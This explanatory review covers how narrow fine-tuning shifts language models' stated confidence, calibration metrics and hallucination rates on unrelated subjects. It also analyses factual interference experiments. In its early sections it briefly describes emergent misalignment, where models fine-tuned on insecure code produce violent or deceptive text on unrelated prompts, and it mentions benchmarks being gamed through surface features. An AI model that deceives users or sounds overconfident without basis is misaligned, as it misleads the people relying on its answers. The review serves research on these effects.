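# How narrow fine-tuning changes a language model's reports of uncertainty in unrelated domains

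## What an uncertainty report is and how a change in it is measured

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It is narrow when the examples all come from one task or subject, such as programming, medical advice or a single kind of factual question. Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's answers on subjects the examples didn't cover, including how confident they sound, how often they express ignorance and how often they contain invented facts. Researchers explain these side effects in four ways: new facts may corrupt similar facts the model had already learned, or training may teach the model to always answer, shift a general disposition, or raise its confidence on every subject. These explanations predict changes in different quantities, and much of the dispute depends on which quantity an experiment measured.

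Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its own code, and an employee later asks the model whether a clause in a lease is enforceable. The answer ends with "90% sure". Before the fine-tuning, answers with that label were right about nine times in ten. The employee can't tell from the answer whether they still are, because the label would look the same either way.

A gap between a model's reported confidence and its accuracy after fine-tuning is not by itself evidence that fine-tuning caused it, because the model may already have been miscalibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six labs, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported confidence of about 98 out of 100 but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the audit's "clean" condition and mildly overconfident in its "buried" one. *Confidence Calibration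 in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven somewhat older models on six question sets and found that they reported 88% confidence on average but answered 79% of questions correctly.

### Base models, assistants and narrow fine-tuning

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text, and its token probabilities tend to be fairly well calibrated. Instruction tuning then trains it on many kinds of requests and answers until it behaves as an assistant. Most experiments on narrow fine-tuning start from this instruction-tuned model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, for example, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use it as the baseline for every change they measure.

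The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given answers token by token. The training signal compares the model's tokens with those of the answer and does not account for whether the model had already learned the fact in that answer.

Many studies save computation by fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed. For a weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the layer uses W + BA (up to a scaling factor). If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, then B and A together have about 262,000 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W.

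The fine-tuning can also be brief. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained LoRA matrices of that width on 5,400 code examples in 43 update steps. When the code contained security flaws, the largest open models they trained then produced violent or deceptive text on prompts unrelated to programming. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples becomes broadly harmful or deceptive on unrelated prompts.

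### What the user sees and what stays hidden

An uncertainty report is any output from which a user can tell how sure the model is. The simplest form is stated confidence, a probability or score that the model writes in digits or words. Words must be converted to numbers before scoring. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) assigns its verbal categories evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, though readers may not see the steps between terms such as "likely" and "very likely" as equal.

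A model can also hedge inside the answer ("I think", "possibly") or abstain, which means declining to answer because it does not know or because the question has no answer. A refusal on safety grounds is not an abstention, even when the wording is similar. An automatic grader that counts both as abstentions will record a change in safety behaviour as a change in reported uncertainty.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's stated confidence may reflect learned rhetoric rather than anything internal. This is a particular concern with fine-tuning, which easily changes how a model speaks. Researchers therefore compare stated confidence with two measures that users normally don't see.

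Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its own answer. Their product is the probability of the whole answer, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 gets 0.68. Long answers get low scores because more probabilities are multiplied together, so many researchers take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens, which raises the score in this example to 0.88. The two formulas give confidence scores 20 points apart for the same answer from the same model. Free text adds another difficulty because the probability of a correct answer is spread over all the ways of wording it.

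Consistency-based confidence measures how often a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly, which avoids the wording problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Consistency was as low as possible, yet each reply gave only a date, with no hedge.

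The measures can give different results for the same model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users and downstream software see only the generated text. A study that finds token probabilities intact after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the employee with the lease can trust the stated 90%.

### Scoring confidence against correctness

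Scoring a model's confidence, whatever its source, requires the confidence in each answer as a number between 0 and 1 and a judgment of whether that answer was right. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are right. The table below uses invented data to show a model's answers to twenty history questions before and after a narrow fine-tune. The stated confidences are the same both times.

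| Stated confidence | Answers | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 70% | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 45% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean: 75% | 20 | 14 (70%) | 12 (60%) |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. Before fine-tuning, the gaps are 7.5, 20 and 30 points, so ECE = 0.4 × 0.075 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.17. Afterwards, the gaps are 20, 20 and 5 points, so ECE = 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17 again.

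The model has become worse in a way any user would care about, but ECE has not changed, because it uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. Before fine-tuning, the 45% answers were right three times in four, so the model was underconfident there. Fine-tuning removed most of that underconfidence but added overconfidence among the most confident answers, and the two changes cancelled. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, a weakness that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress. With all twenty answers in a single bin, fine-tuning raises ECE from 0.05 to 0.15.

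The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, the score rises from 0.218 to 0.258, so it does reflect the damage. A model can push its ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but its Brier score is lowest only when its probabilities match the true frequencies. However, the Brier score combines several things in one number, so a rise does not show whether the model's knowledge or its confidence changed.

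Discrimination is a separate matter from calibration. Its measure, AUC (also written AUROC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

AUC = P(confidence of a right answer > confidence of a wrong answer)

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The twenty answers give 0.62 before fine-tuning and 0.63 after. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) illustrates the difference between calibration and separation with a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the errors. The paper also simulates a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. That model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers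 to bring the error rate down to 5% by withholding doubtful ones.

AUC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it would stay the same if fine-tuning added ten points to every stated confidence. An experimenter who reported only AUC would therefore miss the change that the fourth view predicts.

### Splitting a change into accuracy and confidence

Overconfidence, as Michael and colleagues define it, is mean confidence minus accuracy. It keeps its sign, and its change splits into two parts:

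change in overconfidence = change in mean confidence − change in accuracy

In the table, accuracy falls from 70% to 60% while mean stated confidence stays at 75%, so overconfidence rises from 5 to 15 points. Overconfidence would rise by the same amount in a second model if its accuracy stayed at 70% and its mean stated confidence rose from 75% to 85%. The first model has lost knowledge, but only the second has changed its uncertainty reports. A paper that reports only that "calibration got worse" doesn't show which of these changes occurred.

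Good studies report both confidence and accuracy. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models to state better confidences and compared each measure before and after. On new questions from the training domains, expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.57, while accuracy changed by 0.01, which they could not distinguish from zero, so the improvement came from the change in stated confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) sorts individual samples by whether confidence and answer quality moved together after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

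The accuracy part probably matters a lot, because Michael and colleagues found a strong hard-easy effect, also seen in people: overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and turns into underconfidence on easy ones. A common explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy directly but confidence only loosely. In the hardest version of their test of predicting a person's age at death, which required a guess within one year, models reported 34.2% confidence when the true probability was 9.6%. A fine-tune that damages a model's knowledge of history makes history questions harder for that model, so the same effect would raise its overconfidence even if it had not learned to report higher confidence. Comparing results on the same questions before and after fine-tuning is therefore much better than comparing a history test with a law test of different difficulty.

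Abstention complicates before-and-after comparisons, because confidence and accuracy are usually averaged over only the questions the model answered. Suppose that before fine-tuning a model answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 60 right and abstains on 20. Afterwards it answers all 100, getting the same 60 right and guessing 5 of the other 20 correctly. Its accuracy over all questions rises from 60% to 65%, but its accuracy over attempted questions falls from 75% to 65%. The fall comes entirely from guessing on questions it used to abstain on, not from lost knowledge. Yona and colleagues therefore ask researchers to track both kinds of accuracy, and the number of abstentions should be reported with them.

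### Two meanings of hallucination

The number of hallucinations on the same 100 questions depends on how the word "hallucination" is defined. In the broad sense, a hallucination is a false statement given as fact; Kalai and colleagues speak of plausible falsehoods. By this definition, the model went from 20 hallucinations to 35. Yona and colleagues would not count an error with an honest hedge, since the hedge warns the user.

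Studies of forgetting often define hallucination more narrowly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) counts only wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. By this definition, the model above produced no hallucinations, since all 60 of its earlier correct answers stayed correct. Conversely, a model that now gets ten such questions wrong, but says "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1648" each time, has ten hallucinations by this definition and none by Yona and colleagues' standard.

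The narrow sense is suited to testing whether old knowledge survives. It excludes everything the model never knew, including the questions on which it should abstain, so a result in this sense cannot by itself show whether the model has become less likely to abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

### What TruthfulQA measures

Many of the experiments report a score on TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the questions so that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model of the time answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The best model in the original tests was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

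On TruthfulQA, an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that answered "No comment" to every question would therefore get a perfect truthfulness score, which is why Lin and colleagues score informativeness separately. A fall in the truthfulness score after fine-tuning may mean that the model has lost knowledge, repeats misconceptions it used to avoid, or abstains less often. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post announcing a two-option version of the test, the score depends on both background knowledge and what the post calls a truthful orientation.

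TruthfulQA's scoring does not compare confidence with correctness. The original multiple-choice version uses token probabilities to add up the share that falls on true answers, but it does not check whether the model's more confident answers are right more often. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, the TruthfulQA result worsened by 19.5 percentage points. This is a large loss of truthfulness, but it does not show whether the model also sounded more confident. TruthfulQA can be used to study calibration only if someone collects the model's confidence in each answer, as Steyvers and colleagues did.

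Another weakness of the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA is that the true answer can often be identified without the question. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the original multiple-choice version this way. The two-option version was introduced in response. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) then trained a plain classifier on six surface features of the two-option version's answers, including negations, hedging words and length. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, again without the question, and the number of negations contributed most.

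Part of that is legitimate, since "No, it doesn't" is often the right reply to a myth. Models also scored about the same on the old and new versions, which suggests that they were not exploiting the older flaw much. But fine-tuning easily changes how strongly a model favors negation, hedging and short answers, and on such a test that change could be mistaken for a change in truthfulness.

### How unrelated, and compared with what

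"Unrelated" covers a wide range of distances. Kaplan and colleagues train on facts such as the capital of a state and test on held-out facts of the same relations, so only the particular facts are new. Other tests can move further from the training data, to another type of fact (birthdays after capitals), another task (choosing which of two questions is easier, after training to state a confidence for one), another subject (law after code) or another language. Worse results on other capitals after training on capitals fit the view that similar facts interfere with each other, but they give the employee with the lease little information.

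Dataset names don't reliably show how far a test domain is from the training domain. Steyvers and colleagues test on medical questions after training partly on MMLU-Pro, an academic multiple-choice set that includes health questions. Domingues and colleagues use a set of dangerous requests that includes some for malware, which are closely related to the training of a model that has just learned to write insecure code. They therefore assign every test item to one of 15 subject domains and drop the items that match the training domain. If fewer than 100 items remain for a behaviour, they leave that behaviour out for that dataset.

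Besides distance, a fair test needs two comparisons. The first is with the untuned model, which shows what was there before. The second is with a matched control, tuned on harmless data of the same form, which shows how much of the change comes from the form of the training and how much from its content. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained such a control on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones, using the same settings and random seed. Kaplan and colleagues trained theirs only on facts the model already answered correctly, in the same question-and-answer format as the main experiment. The control's accuracy on held-out facts stayed stable, so they could attribute the drop in accuracy in the main experiment to the new facts.

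Leaving out either comparison can hide an effect. Suppose stated confidence on history questions is 75% for an untuned model, 82% for a control tuned on secure code, and 85% for a model tuned on insecure code. Someone who compares the insecure-code model only with the untuned one will attribute all ten points to the insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein define their effect as the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code models, which is sensible because any fine-tuning causes some drift. By that definition the effect here is three points, and the seven-point rise also seen in the control is excluded. That shared rise is noise in a study of emergent misalignment, but it is the main finding for the view that fine-tuning raises confidence everywhere.

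Either comparison can show a difference that is due to chance. Schreiber and Goldstein ran each of their twelve open models with two random seeds, and three showed a significant effect with only one seed. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once per dataset.

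## The view that learning new facts corrupts similar old ones

A neural network that keeps learning can lose what it learned earlier. Researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s. One explanation of the side effects of fine-tuning is a narrower version of the same problem. A language model stores many facts in the same weights, so training it on a new fact can disturb old ones, especially those it represents in much the same way. If this is right, teaching a model about invented towns should make it lose some facts about real towns but almost none about contract law.

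### Sorting facts by what the model already knew

Testing this requires knowing which training facts are new to the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) developed a method for sorting them, called SLiCK, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S, a base model, under ten prompts, and for each prompt recorded 16 randomly sampled answers and the model's top answer (the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token).

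| Category | How the model answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer right under some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Top answer never right, but some samples are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict located? |

The categories are close to consistency-based confidence, except that they count agreement with the correct answer and not agreement among the samples.

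Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size, varied the share of Unknown facts in them, and trained the model on each for 50 epochs (passes over the data). No fact appeared in both training and test sets, so the model could answer test questions only from what it had learned in pre-training.

The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point the Unknown facts did no harm, since leaving them out gave almost the same accuracy. After it, accuracy fell as the model learned more of them. A straight-line fit across all the runs captured most of the variation (R² = 0.86):

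test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 × (Unknown facts learned / all training facts)

These figures understate the loss of knowledge because they include test questions the model could never answer. On HighlyKnown questions alone, a model trained only on Unknown facts scored 95.6% at its best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 epochs. A model trained only on HighlyKnown facts fell from 98.7% to 98.4%, so long training did little harm by itself.

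### The same experiment with cleaner groups

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the two extreme categories, mostly on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts of four kinds, such as the country a place is in and the language of a written work. They then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts of the same kinds. In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. The control, trained without Unknown facts, ended at 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended at about 85%, compared with 95–97% for their controls.

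Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less well, dropping from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown facts. WeaklyKnown facts were an exception. The model answered about 15–17% of them correctly before training, about 14% after training on known and Unknown facts together, and only 4 or 5% after training on known facts alone. Leaving out new facts therefore prevented damage to well-known facts but not to WeaklyKnown ones, where a hedge would be most useful.

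### Invented places and random identifiers

After a model learns new facts, its accuracy might fall because the new facts are similar to old ones, because it has run out of capacity, or because it has learned to answer even when it lacks the relevant knowledge. To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one a real country at random. Some had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place is in.

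The model learned every invented fact in both conditions. With name-like places, its loss on real places grew with the number of new facts and reached 39 points at a million, but with random identifiers the loss stayed between 0 and 4 points at every scale. If limited capacity had caused the loss, the model should have lost old facts in both conditions. The type of answer mattered little. When invented names or identifiers replaced real countries as the answers, the loss was still 38–41 points for name-like places and about 4 for places with random identifiers.

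Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of each kind and those of real cities (1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles). They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

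| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is the best evidence for the interference view, because the similarity existed before training and the order of damage exactly matches the order of similarity. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that the model learned a habit of answering. With both kinds of name, the model is trained equally often to answer questions it had no basis for answering, but a model might learn that habit only for questions containing strings like "Loc_".

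### Why overlap should cause damage

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with an associative memory, a simple device that pairs keys with answers. Each subject x has a key kₓ, the vector that represents it inside the network. Each possible answer y has a vector u_y. To store a fact, the memory adds the outer product of the answer vector and the key to a matrix W. The whole store is the sum over all subjects, where f(x) is the stored answer for x:

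W = Σₓ u_f(x) kₓᵀ

To look up a subject, the memory multiplies W by the subject's key and compares the result with each answer vector:

score of y for x = u_yᵀ W kₓ

The model selects the answer with the highest score. If all keys were perpendicular to each other, a lookup would return only the subject's own fact, because every other term in the sum would contain the dot product of two different keys, which would be zero. Real keys overlap, so every lookup also picks up a little of other facts.

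Now fine-tune on one new fact, with subject j and answer a. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p_y, and the training loss is −log p_a. The slope of this loss with respect to the score of y is p_y − 1 for the right answer and p_y for every other answer. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore adds

ΔW = η (u_a − ū) kⱼᵀ, where ū = Σ_y p_y u_y

The step pulls the lookup for j towards the right answer and away from the answers the model would otherwise have given. It is another outer product, written into the same matrix as the old facts. For an old subject h, it changes the score of answer y by

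u_yᵀ ΔW k_h = η × u_yᵀ(u_a − ū) × kⱼᵀk_h

The old subject enters this expression only through kⱼᵀk_h, the overlap of the two keys. The disturbance is proportional to this overlap, so it is zero when the keys are at right angles.

A two-dimensional memory can show the effect. Its possible answers are Italy = (1, 0) and Greece = (0, 1), and it stores one fact, that Milan, with key (1, 0), is in Italy. Looking up Milan gives Italy a score of 1 and Greece a score of 0. Bergadena has the key (0.8, 0.6), whose dot product with Milan's key is 0.8. Before any training on Bergadena, looking it up gives Italy a score of 0.8 and Greece a score of 0, which the softmax converts to a 69% probability for Italy.

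One training step at a learning rate of 1 teaches the memory that Bergadena is in Greece. The push u_a − ū is (0, 1) − (0.69, 0.31) = (−0.69, 0.69). Milan receives 0.8 of it, so its score for Italy falls from 1 to 0.45 and its score for Greece rises from 0 to 0.55. The memory now places Milan in Greece. If the new place is instead an identifier with key (0.1, 0.995), the push is (−0.52, 0.52) and Milan receives only a tenth of it. The memory also learns the identifier's country, but it still places Milan in Italy, with scores of 0.95 for Italy and 0.05 for Greece.

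The memory gave its answer for Bergadena a probability of 69% before it had learned anything about it, only because the name resembled Milan. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a similar effect in small models trained on invented biographies. As soon as the models learned facts about individuals, they began making overconfident predictions about people they had never seen. For the damaged fact, however, confidence falls. The memory gave Italy 73% for Milan before the step and gives Greece 53% after it, so someone who could see the probability would get some warning of the error. The derivation does not cover confidence that a model states in words or digits.

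### Many new facts at once

When there are many new facts, their pushes partly cancel because they point towards different answers. The remaining push grows with the square root of S, where S is the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with the old key. Under Kaplan and colleagues' approximation, an old fact is more likely to be lost when S or the learning rate is large, or when its answer led the runner-up by only a small margin. Smaller margins would explain why MaybeKnown facts were damaged more than HighlyKnown ones. The derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, and Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which conditions do more damage.

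Even for that purpose, the formula doesn't fit the paper's own results well. S is a sum of squared cosines, so a million identifiers with a mean cosine of 0.45 give an S of at least 200,000, while ten thousand name-like places can give at most 10,000. The formula therefore predicts more damage from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. These cosines were measured at the model's last layer, so raw similarity there can't be the overlap that determines the damage.

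A likely reason is that all subjects share part of their representation, and this shared part does little harm when the new answers are evenly spread. Kaplan and colleagues assigned countries about equally often, so pushes that affected all real cities alike would mostly have cancelled out. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) models memory this way, with each key combining a direction common to all keys and one of its own. When new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, learning them pushes every old fact along the common direction, towards that part.

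They pre-trained small transformers on two groups of invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on new people whose answers overlapped with those of only one group. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued without further examples from that group, and then declined slowly. When the new answers overlapped with those of both groups, recall declined slowly without collapsing. Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse, so the facts the models had failed to recall were still in their weights.

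Some of what looks like corruption may therefore be a temporary loss of access, and a single accuracy score isn't enough to distinguish the two. The answers also mattered more in these results than in the invented-places experiment. The two findings may be compatible, because Kaplan and colleagues compared accuracy after training with peak accuracy, which wouldn't reveal a collapse that had already reversed.

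### Damage that follows the wording of the question

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled what the model knew by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on biographies of 2,000 of them and left out the other 1,000 so that the model would not know them. Of the 2,000 known people, they used half for fine-tuning and half for testing. Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, has plain questions about each attribute and 12 reasoning tasks, such as deciding whether two people's majors belong to the same field.

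They then fine-tuned on questions about all four attributes, using unknown people for one attribute at a time. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half in every case, from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years. Accuracy on the other three fell by only about 3% in relative terms, but the training data still included known facts about those attributes, so this doesn't show that the damage is confined to one attribute. A set of 1,000 real questions drawn from Wikidata is a better test of spillover, and accuracy on it fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

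Another result is harder to explain by interference alone. When Dang and colleagues made only part of an attribute's training data unknown, the damage grew slowly at first, as long as the remaining known people stayed in the training data. When they removed the known people, including even a few unknown ones caused severe damage. The number of new facts and their overlap with the test facts were the same in both cases, so the known examples must have protected the old facts.

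Dang and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. As the share of unknown people rose, the model attended less to the person's name when it produced the answer, and accuracy fell along with attention. They also added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their values before training. This greatly reduced the damage to the affected attribute and to the Wikidata questions. But the penalty also reduced the accuracy of a model trained only on known facts by 3.7%.

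If the model attends less to the name, it must attend more to the words around it, and damage should then spread to questions with similar wording. To test this, Dang and colleagues trained a model on one reasoning task about unknown people and measured the damage on reworded versions of that task.

| Tested question, compared with the trained one | Token overlap | Fall in performance (%) |
|---|---|---|
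| Identical | 1.00 | 25.57 |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.80 |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.61 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.65 |
| Different wording, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.90 |

They conclude that hallucinations spread mainly through shared wording and much less through shared meaning.

### Shared words or shared representation?

This seems to conflict with Kaplan and colleagues, who attribute the damage to overlapping semantic representations, but both findings could be true because the experiments varied different parts of the question. Kaplan and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed the name of the place, while Dang and colleagues drew all the people's names from the same lists and changed the wording around them.

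Neither design separates words from meaning very well. "Bergadena" resembles a city to the model because it contains pieces of city names, so replacing those pieces with identifier fragments removes both the shared tokens and the shared representation. Dang and colleagues do vary wording and meaning separately, but their "different meaning" questions are not very different. In one pair, the questions are whether a person's birth year is odd and whether it is even, and the model must retrieve the same year for both. Some of the "different wording" questions are also stilted, such as whether a year "when considered as an integer" falls under "the category of odd values". If the model was less accurate on these to begin with, its accuracy had less room to fall.

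An experiment could separate the two explanations by first teaching the model enough about Loc_fcfb46ee as a city, including its streets, river and mayor, that the model represents it much as it represents Milan. If teaching the model which countries many such identifiers belong to then damaged its knowledge of real cities, shared tokens would not be necessary for the damage. Until someone runs this experiment, the simplest reading is that the damage depends on how similarly the model represents the new and old facts, and that shared wording is one common source of that similarity.

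### New facts that surface where they don't belong

Interference can also make a model give the new fact as the answer to other questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each ending in one of 12 keywords. After training on a text that associated the color vermilion with joy, the model also used vermilion to describe sand, human skin and polluted water, in place of answers it had previously given with high certainty. Showing the model a text three times, spread out among ordinary training data, was enough to produce the effect.

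The leak depended on how surprising the keyword was in its text. There was very little leakage when the model had assigned the keyword a probability above about one in a thousand before training. The associative memory correctly predicts less leakage for more probable keywords, because its push towards the new answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for that answer. But it doesn't explain the threshold, because 1 − p hardly changes as p falls from one in ten to one in a hundred thousand.

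The view could still hold if surprising texts take more learning in total and so disturb old facts more. Sun and colleagues checked whether leakage rose with memorization of the text. It did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and they write that they still do not understand the mechanism. They did show that surprise has a causal role. When they rewrote a text so that intermediate ideas led up to the keyword, leakage fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other two.

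Similarity limited the spread here too. After training on the vermilion text, the keyword leaked mostly into questions about colors. It also leaked into questions about countries or jobs, but much less. Sun and colleagues measure leakage as the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand counts as a hundredfold increase, even though a user would still almost never see the word.

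### Treatments as tests of the account

If interference causes the damage, blocking it should save the old facts while still letting the model learn the new ones. Kaplan and colleagues tried this with self-distillation. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy, and continued training on the full mixture with a penalty for departing from the copy's output probabilities:

loss = loss on the training answers + λ × KL(frozen copy, current model)

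KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With self-distillation, the drop in accuracy on held-out facts shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned 93% of the Unknown facts, compared with 95% under ordinary training. Penalizing how far the weights moved was much less effective, leaving held-out accuracy at 81%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. LoRA reached at most 83%, so it does not protect old facts on its own.

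The associative memory accounts for this difference. The size of a weight update doesn't depend on which old keys it overlaps, so a penalty on size can't target the facts at risk. A penalty on outputs acts on the scores that interference would change. Applying this penalty only to the frozen copy's 76 most probable tokens worked nearly as well as applying it to all tokens, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect. However, holding a model to its earlier outputs would also preserve an earlier habit or disposition, so self-distillation's success doesn't establish that interference is the cause.

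Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers and froze the feed-forward layers, where Zucchet and colleagues found that new facts quickly corrupt stored ones. Held-out accuracy stayed at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the Unknown facts. The result therefore mostly repeats the control that left those facts out, which makes it a weaker test of this view than it appears. Kaplan and colleagues are also inconsistent about how well attention-only training works. In their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training the whole attention block gives the best accuracy, but when they discuss the larger models, they call this insufficient and recommend training a single part of the block.

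Both treatments also helped in more ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Held-out factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard training, 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 points with attention-only training. The effect was small in absolute terms, since standard training ended only 2.6 points below the untuned model on a test of 229 questions.

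Dang and colleagues propose a treatment, KnownPatch, that changes only the order of the training data. They trained a model on unknown facts first and a small set of known facts last. When known facts made up 20% of the data, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and clearly more accurate than one trained on the same data shuffled together. The known facts were about different people from those in the test, so the model was not relearning the test answers. KnownPatch helped even with attributes that were missing from the final set.

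The simplest version of the interference account has trouble explaining this. The associative memory roughly sums its updates, so their order should make little difference, and training on other facts can't recover an overwritten one. The results make more sense if much of the damage is a shared loss of access, of the kind Palit and colleagues describe, which a few known examples could reverse. They would also make sense if those examples taught the model to answer from memory again.

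In a last treatment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the Unknown half of their training questions with "I don't know". The model then correctly answered 61.8% of the questions it attempted, both at its best stopping point and after 50 epochs, while under ordinary training accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. But it attempted only 58.7% of the questions at its best stopping point and 55.6% at the end, so it correctly answered 36.3% and then 34.4% of all questions, fewer than under ordinary training. It must have abstained on some questions that it could have answered. Overlap would also produce this, since "I don't know" can spread to similar subjects just as "Greece" does.

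### What the account predicts for remote subjects

The account predicts little damage where keys barely overlap. Gekhman and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence, because they kept seven kinds of question out of training. Training on questions such as where a place is located lowered accuracy on held-out kinds, such as who founded a company, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained kinds. The account predicts the smaller loss, but accuracy on the held-out kinds still fell. Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers without a basis in what it knew.

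Both explanations remain open because the unseen questions were not very remote. They were still short questions about a named thing, with short answers, and the results of Dang and colleagues suggest that sharing this form may be enough for some damage to spread. Their Wikidata questions also had this form, and the largest model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, lost about 10% of its accuracy on them on average. The loss varied a lot depending on which attribute contained the unknown facts.

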